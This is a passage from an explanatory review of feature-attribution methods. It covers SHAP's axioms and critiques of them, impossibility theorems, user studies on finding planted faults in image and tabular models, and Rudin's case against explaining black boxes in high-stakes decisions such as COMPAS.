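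## What do SHAP's mathematical guarantees establish?

Agreement between explanation methods is weak evidence that any of them is right. SHAP seemed to have stronger support because Lundberg and Lee had proved it is the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties. Without disputing the proof, their critics question what a user can conclude from a SHAP score, and whether the properties hold for the model itself or only for a function SHAP builds from it.

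### The axioms

Four axioms single out Shapley's formula. They concern v, the function that gives each set of players (in SHAP, features) its value:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the full set minus the value of the empty set. For attributions, this is completeness.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every set get equal shares.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any set gets nothing.
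- Additivity: if a new game's values are the sums of two other games' values, each player's share in it is the sum of their shares in the other two.

Lundberg and Lee's three properties (local accuracy, missingness and consistency) lead to the same formula, through a proof that Young published in 1985. Lundberg and Lee concluded that any method of the same additive form that is not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy, consistency or both. They gave LIME as an example and described its weights as a heuristic choice. LIME's attributions for the risk score f = 2a + 3ab did not add up to the prediction. SHAP users could defend an attribution of (3.5, 1.5) by citing a short list of reasonable requirements, while LIME users had no such list to cite.

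Some of the axioms are less natural than others. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) singles out additivity, which a game theory textbook calls "mathematically convenient". Without additivity, other rules can satisfy the remaining three axioms. One such rule divides the total equally among all features that have any effect, which would give (2.5, 2.5) for the risk score.

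Kumar and colleagues think additivity suits only models that are themselves sums. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features that both average zero, and the input is (10, 0.1). The output is 1. If only one feature is known, the expected output is 0, so SHAP gives each feature half the credit. The scores are equal even though raising the second feature by 0.1 would add 1 to the output, while raising the first by 0.1 would add only 0.01.

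### Does a positive score mean that the output rises?

People often want to know how a model would respond to a change. A rejected applicant may ask whether a higher income would help, and hospital staff may ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether attributions can answer such questions.

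The analysis covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. When a model is a sum of functions of single features, a linear method gives each feature the attribution that its own function would get alone.

Even in a model with one feature, the attribution does not determine whether increasing the feature raises the output. Let the baseline be 0, with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. By completeness, the attribution at x = 1 must be f(1) − f(0) = 1. Both f(x) = x and f(x) = 3x − 2x² meet these conditions, but at x = 1 the first is rising and the second, which peaks at 0.75, is falling. A user who took the positive score as advice to increase x would raise the first model's output and lower the second's. Models that behave identically near x = 1 can also get different scores. A third model that equals x near 1 but has the value −4 at the baseline gets a score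 of 5.

Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a general result by treating the user as running a statistical test. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature near the input, and the alternative that it falls. Using only the attributions, the user decides whether to reject the null hypothesis. Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Each is measured on the model for which it is lowest. A user who ignores the attributions and rejects at random with probability 0.3 has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. The two always sum to 1 for random guessing and would sum to 2 for a perfect test.

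The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- The feature can vary around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size are rich enough, but linear models are not.

Under these assumptions, for any complete and linear method and any way of using its attributions,

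specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

To prove this, Bilodeau and colleagues take one model that rises near the input and one that falls. Nothing restricts how the models behave far from the input, so the researchers adjust the slope of a linear piece there until the average output over the baseline gives the attribution they want. This lets them give both models the same attribution. If a user who sees that attribution rejects the null hypothesis with probability h, the specificity is at most 1 − h and the sensitivity is at most h.

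Han and colleagues showed that every explanation fails in some neighbourhood. SHAP can fail even in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of the input being explained. Bilodeau and colleagues prove, however, that for small enough changes to the input, the plain gradient can tell a model that responds to a feature from one that doesn't.

The theorem rules out a guarantee for all models, but SHAP might still work for most of them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore studied averages over a family of very simple models. Suppose, for example, that f(x) = ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and that the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.6. At x = 1, the attribution is then 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. These have opposite signs when a lies between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time. The researchers proved that, across the whole family, the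 attribution has the wrong sign in more than 25% but less than 50% of cases.

They then ran tests on real data from five tables and three image collections. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and computed attributions for 20 test examples. To find the right answers, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. They then checked whether the attributions predicted if increasing the feature would raise the output more than decreasing it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all cases, even though the networks were 80% to 100% accurate on the four tables where they predicted a class rather than a number. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some tables, but no method did so on images.

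Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that these tasks favour methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input. The image test was also hard for SHAP because it concerned single pixels, while the software they used hides groups of pixels at a time. The results for tables are therefore more informative.

They recommend querying the model directly instead. To test whether a feature matters near an input, a user can change it at random many times and check whether the output changes. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate, this test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity approaches 1 as the number of queries grows. In their example, about 20,000 queries are enough to test whether changing ten features by 5% can shift the output by more than 1%, with a sensitivity of over 90%. By their formula, a single feature would need only five queries, but the number grows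 exponentially with the number of features. Direct querying is therefore practical for specific questions about a few features, but not for a general survey of a model.

### Absent features and the dispute over correlation

The proof by Bilodeau and colleagues covers only one of two versions of SHAP, which differ in how they fill in absent features. Conditional SHAP draws values that are plausible given the known features, so it will not fill in 30 years of employment for a 19-year-old applicant. Marginal SHAP draws values from the data as a whole, regardless of the known features. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP conditionally, but this version is hard to compute, so they allowed users to simplify it by assuming that the features are independent. This assumption makes Kernel SHAP marginal in practice.

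In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that the marginal shortcut is correct and that the conditional definition should be dropped. In their example, the model is f = x₁, and x₂ is a perfect copy of x₁ that the model ignores. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the average output is 1/2. When both are 1, the output is 1. In the conditional version, knowing x₂ reveals x₁, so x₂ alone raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, and each feature gets 1/4. In the marginal version, knowing x₂ doesn't change the expected output, so x₁ gets 1/2 and x₂ gets 0.

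Janzing and colleagues support the marginal version with a causal argument. A computer program's inputs cause its output, regardless of how the things they describe affect one another. An analyst should therefore measure one input's effect by setting it by hand and leaving the others at their usual distribution. If the analyst instead observes the input's value and updates beliefs about the others, their effects get mixed into the result. Janzing and colleagues wanted to stop other researchers from "improving" SHAP with better conditional estimates, and they note that the SHAP software for tree models had meanwhile switched to the marginal version.

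*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) explains that the copy can get a score without violating the dummy axiom because the axioms apply to the value function v, not to the model f. The model doesn't use x₂, but x₂ still affects v because v also depends on the data. Different choices of v yield different Shapley values, each unique for its own v, so the paper concludes that the uniqueness result is "meaningless" as a reason to prefer one explanation.

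Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model that predicts the progression of diabetes using three of the ten features recorded for 442 patients. Conditional SHAP gave non-zero scores to the other seven. Conditional SHAP is also sensitive to tiny changes in the data. The simplest way to estimate a conditional average is to average over the patients who share the known value. If a little noise makes every value unique, the only match is the patient in question, and all ten features get identical scores. Sundararajan and Najmi also tried counting near matches, but could not say how near they should be.

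They recommend Baseline Shapley, which replaces the values of absent features with those from a single reference input and has its own uniqueness theorem. It always gives a score of zero to features the model doesn't use. But someone has to choose the reference, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that a reference of all zeros can give odd results, because the meaning of zero is often arbitrary. If the reference is the average person, someone of average height and weight gets a score of zero for both.

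Some defend conditional SHAP because a score for an unused feature can be useful. For example, a lender's model may ignore race but use postcodes that predict it. Kumar and colleagues describe the view that an explanation should reveal such proxies. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that an auditor who sees a score for race could wrongly conclude that the model uses it. The first view concerns whether race carries information about the output, and the second concerns whether the output depends on race as an input.

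Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22". The conditional version requires a separate distribution for every set of features, which means 1,024 for ten features. Its results also depend on which features the analyst includes. Suppose both problems in the risk score are rare and independent, so that the conditional scores of the applicant who has both are about 3.5 for missed payments and 1.5 for debts. If the analyst adds a column that repeats the debts and that the model ignores, the score for missed payments rises to 4, and debts and their copy get 0.5 each, although the model and the applicant have not changed. If the original column recorded a protected characteristic and the copy an innocuous one, two fairness audits of the same model could produce different figures depending on whether they included the copy.

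The marginal version avoids this, but it queries the model on impossible inputs, a weakness Hooker and Mentch also found in permutation importance. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a model's third feature is always the product of the first two, and almost every input that marginal SHAP creates breaks this rule. One proposed compromise averages only over feature orders in which causes come before their effects. It gives a redundant effect no credit, but the scores then depend on how much the analyst knows about the causes.

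Researchers have not settled on one way to fill in absent features. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common ones: at random, conditionally, and by following a causal model of the data. The argument by Janzing and colleagues is convincing for the narrow question of which inputs the program uses, but a user has to know that this is the question.

### A score of zero for the feature that decides

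SHAP scores can mislead even when the features are independent and the two versions coincide. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, use a model with two on/off features:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to be explained is (1, 1), with an output of 1. As long as x₁ is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of x₂, so the researchers call x₁ relevant to this prediction and x₂ irrelevant. More generally, a feature is relevant if it belongs to some smallest possible set of features whose values guarantee the prediction.

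If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 0.75. Knowing only x₁ raises the expected output to 1, and knowing only x₂ raises it to 1.25. If x₁ comes first, it adds 0.25 and x₂ adds nothing. If x₂ comes first, it adds 0.5 and x₁ then subtracts 0.25. Across the two orders, the relevant feature, x₁, averages 0, while the irrelevant feature, x₂, averages 0.25 and so gets all the credit.

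This example belongs to a longer series. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that relevant features can score zero and that irrelevant ones can outrank them. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such reversals occur in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, and *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) calls the approach "fundamentally flawed". Real models may have smoother outputs than these small tables, but *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a continuous model on which SHAP produces the same error.

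Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. Their theorem does not strictly apply here, because the proof needs features with more than a few values and a rule is either in force or not. But x₁ in the example above also has only two values, and its score is zero because two effects cancel out.

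In 2025, Marques-Silva and colleagues blamed the function v instead of Shapley's formula. They kept the formula and proposed a new v, which is 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the example, v is 1 for every set that contains x₁ and 0 for the rest, so x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. With this v, an irrelevant feature always gets 0.

Their program, nuSHAP, estimates these scores by averaging over random orders. Checking a complicated model on every possible input would take too long, so the program checks a sample. It counts a set of features as sufficient if every sampled input that matches the original on those features has the same prediction. When there are many features, few sampled inputs will match on even a handful of them, so a set may pass only because the sample contains no counterexample.

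Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from SHAP and nuSHAP on ten tables and on MNIST digits, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top features. When they ranked the features by their original SHAP scores, the mean overlap was 0.00 on MNIST and at most 0.21 on five of the tables. They report "essentially no correlation", which is too strong for the smaller tables, since the overlap was about 0.7 on one with six features and 0.84 on one with four. They want researchers to reassess the main conclusions of the many papers that rely on SHAP. However, the comparison doesn't show that users are better off with nuSHAP.

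The correction discards information about the size of each feature's effect. For the applicant with both missed payments and large debts, only the two facts together guarantee a risk score of exactly 5, so the corrected scores are (0.5, 0.5). These no longer show that missed payments alone raise the risk score by 2 and that large debts alone don't change it. The corrected scores measure how often a feature completes a guarantee instead of dividing up an amount, as the original SHAP scores do. A low SHAP score for a relevant feature is an error only if the user wanted to know about guarantees.

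### Two equally good models and one ranking

The problems so far concern a single model. *The Attribution Impossibility*, whose comparison of 50 tumour models appeared in the previous section, also contains a theorem about rankings across models. It lists three things one might want from a ranking of features:

- It is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
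- It is stable if it is the same for every model trained for the task.
- It is complete if it decides every pair, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with completeness in the sense of attributions that add up.)

No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two models rank a pair of features in opposite orders. Suppose a table records income twice, as x₁ and x₂. One model computes 3x₁ + x₂ and another computes x₁ + 3x₂, so both predict four times the income for every real applicant. For an applicant whose income is one unit above average, marginal SHAP gives (3, 1) for the first model and (1, 3) for the second. A complete ranking must put one column first, and a stable ranking must put the same column first for both models. A ranking that does both is unfaithful to one of the models.

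Such pairs of models are easy to find. If two features play the same role in the data, swapping the two inputs in any model that relies more on the first gives an equally accurate model that relies more on the second. The paper reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. The proof checker Lean has verified the theorem.

*The Attribution Impossibility* proposes giving up completeness by training many models, averaging their attributions and accepting ties. In the example, the average is (2, 2). According to the paper, using 25 or more models brings the rate of reversals below 1%. Conditional SHAP doesn't escape the theorem either, because it produces the same tie without averaging. Knowing either column reveals the other, so both get 2 in both models.

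A tie is acceptable for a researcher who wants to know whether income matters for repayment, because the two columns are indistinguishable in the data. But an engineer who wants to know what happens if one column is missing needs the scores for the model in use. For the first model, losing x₁ does three times as much damage as losing x₂, a difference the average doesn't show.

### Scores as shares of a difference

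None of these results shows an error in SHAP's arithmetic. *The Attribution Impossibility* says that SHAP correctly computes the Shapley values of each model. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* describes these values as a way to distribute the difference between a prediction and a baseline, which suggests a defence of SHAP. In the example with x₁ and x₂, the prediction exceeds the average by 0.25, and SHAP divides exactly that amount among the features. Learning that x₂ is 1 raises the expected output because it rules out the lowest value in the table. On this defence, the mistake is to read the score as showing what would change the prediction.

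Two groups of critics disagree about a case where this reading matters. Suppose a model adds two independent features, both with a value of 2. The first averages 1.9 and the second 1.2, so their SHAP scores are 0.1 and 0.8. Sundararajan and Najmi say the unequal scores violate symmetry, because the model treats the two features alike and they have the same value. Janzing and colleagues find the scores sensible, because the second feature is further from its average and so does more to make the output unusual. They consider such scores particularly useful for understanding outliers.

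When the marginal version of SHAP is computed exactly, a non-zero score proves that the model uses the feature somewhere, because unused features always get zero. But a feature that the model does use can also get zero, as x₁ does.

The defence works only if users want to know why an output differs from the average, and Kumar and colleagues doubt that they often do. People usually ask why something happened instead of what they expected. The average output may not be one that anyone would expect, or even one that the model can produce. In the table of x₁ and x₂, for example, the average is 0.75, but no input has that output.

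Applicants are more likely to ask what they can change. Kumar and colleagues imagine a score of 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the population. The average score is 0 and someone with x = 1 scores 2, so the SHAP value for x is 2. That value correctly measures how far this person is above the average. The person might also take it as a reason to increase x, although they already have the highest possible score.

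Choosing a more desirable baseline does not solve this, because a Shapley value averages a feature's effect over the orders in which features can be changed, and that average rarely matches the effect of any single action. The applicant with missed payments and large debts could use a debt-free applicant with a clean record as the baseline. SHAP would then attribute 3.5 points to the missed payments, but clearing them would lower the risk score by 5 if the debts remained and by 2 if the debts had already been paid off.

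## Did the explanations help people find errors in models?

A rejected loan applicant needs an attribution to show what to change, but an engineer looking for faults in a model only needs it to lead to the fault. Early evidence was encouraging, since LIME's explanations had helped students notice the snow in Ribeiro and colleagues' husky experiment. Other researchers then planted different faults in models, tested more methods and watched professionals use them. Most of their studies date from 2019 to 2023 and concern classifiers of images or tables, so they are a poor guide to how attributions perform on the large language models of 2026.

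### Planted faults in image classifiers

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network on pictures in which they had pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network also sorted 97% of empty backgrounds correctly into sky and bamboo, so it had learned the scenery. They then compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with a mask that marked only the background as important. Thirteen of the methods did point to the planted fault, with a structural similarity (SSIM) to the mask between 0.44 and 0.70 out of 1. The other two, both variants of SmoothGrad, scored below 0.08.

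The maps were much less useful for finding wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels of 10% of the training images and trained a network on the resulting data. For each mislabelled image, they compared this network's map with the map from a network that had learned the correct label. The structural similarity (SSIM) of the two maps, which is 1 for identical images, ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, depending on the method. This is not very surprising, since a saliency map shows where the evidence is, and a bird is in the same place whether it is labelled "bird" or "dog".

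They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). With plain gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on the background. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the faulty model's maps highlighted the wrong part of the image, but some recommended it anyway. They more firmly rejected models with wrong training labels or reset weights, mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. Everyone saw maps, so the study can't show how people would have judged the models without them.

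In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked whether explanations help people detect a model's reliance on spurious cues when they don't know which cue to look for. Spurious cues go with a label in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. In the study's training images, one class had a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. The networks classified hand X-rays by age, assessed knee X-rays or recognised dog breeds. The researchers counted a network as faulty if it assigned more than 85% of images from other classes to the cue's class once the cue was added, and as sound if it did so for fewer than 10%.

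When an image contained the tag, both the faulty and the sound networks' maps highlighted it. For dog breeds, the plain gradient's SSIM with a mask of the tag was 0.71 for the faulty network and 0.76 for the sound one, so on average the tag stood out at least as much when the network didn't use it. None of the four attribution methods reliably exposed the blur.

The researchers also compared maps of clean images, which an engineer might have if nobody had noticed the tag. For hand X-rays, the plain gradient maps of the faulty and sound networks had an SSIM of 0.37, which is weak similarity on the researchers' scale, so the fault had changed the maps. But an engineer usually has no sound copy of the network for comparison, and a map of a clean image can't highlight a tag that isn't there. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations can expose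 unknown cues, and its results are more favorable to some types of explanation.

In the user study, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible spurious cues. Besides SmoothGrad, they tested TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user defines, and a method that lists the most influential training images. The table gives the median ratings.

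| Explanation | Sound model, uninformed | Sound model, informed | Faulty model, uninformed | Faulty model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

SmoothGrad made uninformed participants more cautious about the faulty model, by a statistically significant amount. But their rating of 3 was the middle of the scale, and a company might well release a model on that advice. Only informed participants with TCAV rejected the faulty model. TCAV can test for a cue, such as stripes, only if someone has already thought of it.

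### Implanted triggers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, scored attributions without human judges. They implanted trojans in a network, meaning hidden rules that tie a trigger to a wrong label. For one trojan, they added a smiley-face emoji to about one in every 3,000 training images and relabeled those images as bullfrogs, so the network learned to label any image with the emoji a bullfrog. Since they knew where each trigger was, they knew which pixels an attribution should highlight. They ran 16 attribution methods on 100 images with triggers.

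The first test measured the average difference between each map and a mask with 1 for trigger pixels and 0 elsewhere. Most methods usually came closer to this mask than an edge detector did, but most almost always did worse than a blank map of zeros. The only one that often did better than the blank map was occlusion, an older method that covers one part of the image at a time and records how far the score falls.

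A map can have a larger error than a blank one and still be informative, as Casper and colleagues conceded. The trigger covered 64 by 64 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, or 8.2% of the area, so a blank map has an average error of 0.082. A map that gave every trigger pixel a score of 1 and every other pixel 0.1 would have an error of 0.092, although anyone could see the trigger in it. In the revised version of the paper, they dropped the blank map, measured correlation with the mask instead and added another network. Occlusion was again the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. The plain gradient, LIME and three other methods beat it on average by modest margins, but integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and Kernel SHAP did not.

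Occlusion may have done well partly because the triggers were compact, since it struggles with very small features, very large ones and combinations of features. Casper and colleagues add that networks tie implanted triggers strongly to their labels, so real faults may be harder to find. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) had already warned that results from such tests might not carry over to real use.

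The test also supplied images that contained the trigger, and an engineer who doesn't suspect a fault may not have any. Casper and colleagues therefore tried nine other methods, which construct pictures of possible triggers without needing such images. For each method, 100 people tried to pick the true trigger from eight options. Fewer than half chose correctly even with the best methods, though random guessing would be right only 12.5% of the time.

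### Abnormalities in medical images

Doctors might use a saliency map to find an abnormality or to check that a model looked in the right place. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) tested eight saliency methods, and all of them were worse at locating abnormalities than networks built for that task. Each also failed at least one of the study's criteria, which included a weight-randomization test. The researchers recommend detection or segmentation models, which mark an object's position or outline, for locating abnormalities.

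In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on chest X-rays showing ten common conditions. All seven consistently did worse than the radiologists, Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'*. The 2022 paper adds that Grad-CAM fell furthest short of the human benchmark on small abnormalities and those with complex shapes, which its coarse grid would explain.

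Results were even worse for three-dimensional scans in *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, which proposes a rival to Grad-CAM. A radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps without knowing which method had produced them. Only 37 highlighted a slice of the scan that contained the lesion, and none accurately marked its core.

These tests don't settle whether a map can expose a faulty model. If a map misses a tumour, the method may have failed, or the map may correctly show that the model relied on something else. Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM located abnormalities better when the model was more confident, which fits both explanations. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, a study of the eye disease glaucoma, found that maps for diseased eyes matched medical criteria on the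 researchers' own images. On images from other sources, the networks were less accurate and the maps no longer matched those criteria, so the maps may have reflected a real weakness in the networks.

There is some evidence that saliency maps help doctors make a diagnosis. *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* cites a tuberculosis study in which 10 of 13 physicians were more accurate with visual explanations than without them. The sample is small, and explanations that help doctors use a good model may not help them recognise a bad one.

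### Data scientists with SHAP

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company look for faults in a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. Five used SHAP on a set of decision trees. The other six used a generalized additive model (GAM), an inherently interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. The researchers built six common problems into the exercise. In one, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, as careless handling of missing values might do. This produced a spike in predicted income at 38.

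Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as a find. They did best on two problems they could spot without studying the charts closely. Ten of the 11 realised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work today, and eight saw that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model. The other four problems were faults in the features, and participants made only 11 of a possible 44 finds. Four noticed the spike at 38. One participant who used the GAM accepted the spike with the words "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Nobody worked without a tool, so the study doesn't show whether SHAP or the GAM made people better or worse at finding faults.

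Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Some saw an explanation in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were rightly less confident in the model, but they found the explanations about as reasonable as the others did and were about as willing to deploy the model. Across all groups, roughly two-thirds gave the model a high rating for deployment. Fewer than 6% could accurately describe what the scores in any of the charts meant. Many trusted the tools because they were public and popular, like the participants in Krishna and colleagues' survey who chose a method for its reputation.

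Participants read the GAM's charts more accurately than SHAP's and found them less tiring. Caruana, one of the researchers, had helped develop such models. More experienced participants read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model, so training may prevent some of the misuse.

### How attributions exposed real shortcuts

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used LRP to examine an image classifier that recognised horses very well. On certain horse pictures, the maps highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the picture's source. They compared this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading his questioners' facial expressions, and couldn't answer when he didn't see a face (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*,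 2024). About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. The collection was a standard benchmark, but the tags had gone unnoticed because people rarely look through all 9,963 images. The finding holds up despite LRP's poor results in the weight-randomization test.

The LRP map suggested that the classifier was relying on the tag, and Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this by editing pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the classifier became much less sure of its answer, while the output of a deep network trained for the same task hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer switched from "car" to "horse". These experiments would convince even someone who completely distrusted LRP.

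The deep network also had a fault, which the researchers missed when they inspected its maps by eye but found after a program grouped the maps by similarity. In one group of aeroplane pictures, the maps highlighted the borders, where the software had added padding to make the images square. The padding in aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

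DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (one of the inventors of SHAP) examined models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and had evidence of a fault before they looked at any saliency maps. Many such models had learned from positive cases in one collection and negative cases in another, so they could succeed by recognising the collection. According to the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where the three worked, the models did well on new images from the original source, but their accuracy fell by half on images from elsewhere. The researchers then used saliency maps and networks that generate images. The maps highlighted text markers and the corners of the X-rays, sometimes instead of the lungs.

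The drop in accuracy showed that something was wrong, and the maps suggested what it was. Without the drop, the highlighted markers would have been weaker evidence, since Adebayo and colleagues found that maps also highlight tags that a network ignores. It also helped that the team examined far more examples than participants in the user studies did. The team audited hundreds of models and thousands of X-rays, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Janizek said that a model might seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems became clear only over many images.

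The shortcuts in both cases were also easy to see and separate from the object, like the snow behind the wolves. Attributions did poorly on blurred backgrounds and wrong labels, which are neither easy to see nor separate from the object. The individual successes show that experts can use attributions to find real faults in models. They don't show how often such searches succeed, because researchers seldom publish the ones that find nothing.

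Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects that a model relies on a visible cue to compute attributions for the class associated with the cue, using images that contain it. Given the false alarms, the next step should be to remove the cue or add it to other images, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the tag. However, a check that uses the same faulty data can miss the fault. One of Kaur and colleagues' participants tested the average ages in the income data and reported, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" Both results came from the data with the false ages, so their agreement was no evidence that the ages were right.

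## Should high-stakes decisions rest on explained black boxes at all?

A defendant with a high risk score or a patient with a worrying diagnosis usually can't check a doubtful explanation by editing the input and running the model again, as an engineer can. For such decisions, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people should use inherently interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. She holds that explanations of black boxes are unreliable and that black boxes are seldom necessary. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the article in 2019, and defenders of post-hoc explanation still reply to it.

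### Explanations that match most predictions

Rudin mostly uses "explanation" to mean a surrogate, a second, simpler model that is supposed to reproduce most of the black box's behaviour. She argues that if a surrogate matched the black box's calculation completely, a court could discard the black box and use the surrogate. Any other surrogate is wrong for some inputs. One that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about one person in ten, and Rudin concludes that nobody can then trust either model.

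The first part of this argument works for explanations of a whole model, but a statement about one prediction can be exact and still much shorter than the model. Under the risk score f = 2a + 3ab, clearing the missed payments of an applicant with both problems would lower the score from 5 to 0. That statement is exact, but it can't replace the formula. Rudin gives a similar example of an interpretable model with hundreds of rules, any one of which is enough to refuse a loan. The lender only has to show a rejected applicant the one rule that applied.

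A surrogate model's failure to match the black box in 10% of cases doesn't by itself justify withdrawing all trust. Anyone who can run both models on an applicant can check whether they agree about that applicant. A bad surrogate also doesn't make the black box less accurate, and people can measure the black box's accuracy separately. The level of agreement needed depends on the use. An engineer who tests every suggested explanation can tolerate a few false ones, but a court that gives a defendant a false reason wrongs that person, even if its other explanations are good.

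A surrogate can agree with the black box and still use different features. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Because all three are correlated, a surrogate could mimic such a model fairly well with a rule that black defendants will be arrested again, which would wrongly imply that the model uses race. Slack and colleagues produced the opposite error. They built classifiers that used race, and LIME and SHAP failed to detect it. Rudin proposes calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, which is a fair description.

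An explanation can also be true but leave out what matters. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky with two saliency maps, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and the maps look nearly the same. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, compare such a map to an estate agent who says a house's price is due to its roof and backyard but doesn't explain how they affected it. A better agent would compare the roof and backyard with those of similar houses.

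### The COMPAS risk score

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Using data from Broward County, Florida, the news organisation ProPublica reported in *Machine Bias* (2016) that the score was biased against black defendants. COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The reporters also fitted a statistical model to the scores and found that, with age, gender, criminal history and later offences held constant, black defendants were 77% more likely to get a higher risk rating for violent crime.

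The reporters' model was in effect a surrogate, and its use of race doesn't show that COMPAS uses race. The reporters sorted defendants into three broad age groups. Suppose a score depends only on age, and is 8 for defendants aged 18 to 20 and 6 for those aged 21 to 24, but the surrogate puts them all in one group. If three-quarters of the black defendants in this group and one-quarter of the white ones are under 21, the black defendants' average score is 7.5 and the white defendants' is 6.5. The surrogate then attributes the one-point difference to race, though race plays no part in the score. Rudin thinks this may be the main flaw that *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), by the criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, identified in the reporters' analysis.

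*The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) tried to work out how COMPAS uses age. At any age, people without a criminal record should have the lowest scores, so the lower edge of a plot of scores against age should show the effect of age alone. The documentation describes a weighted sum, which would make this edge a straight line. Instead, the edge for general reoffending fell by 0.056 per year of age up to 33, by 0.033 per year up to 50 and by 0.021 per year after that. Three broad age groups fit this curve badly, especially among the young.

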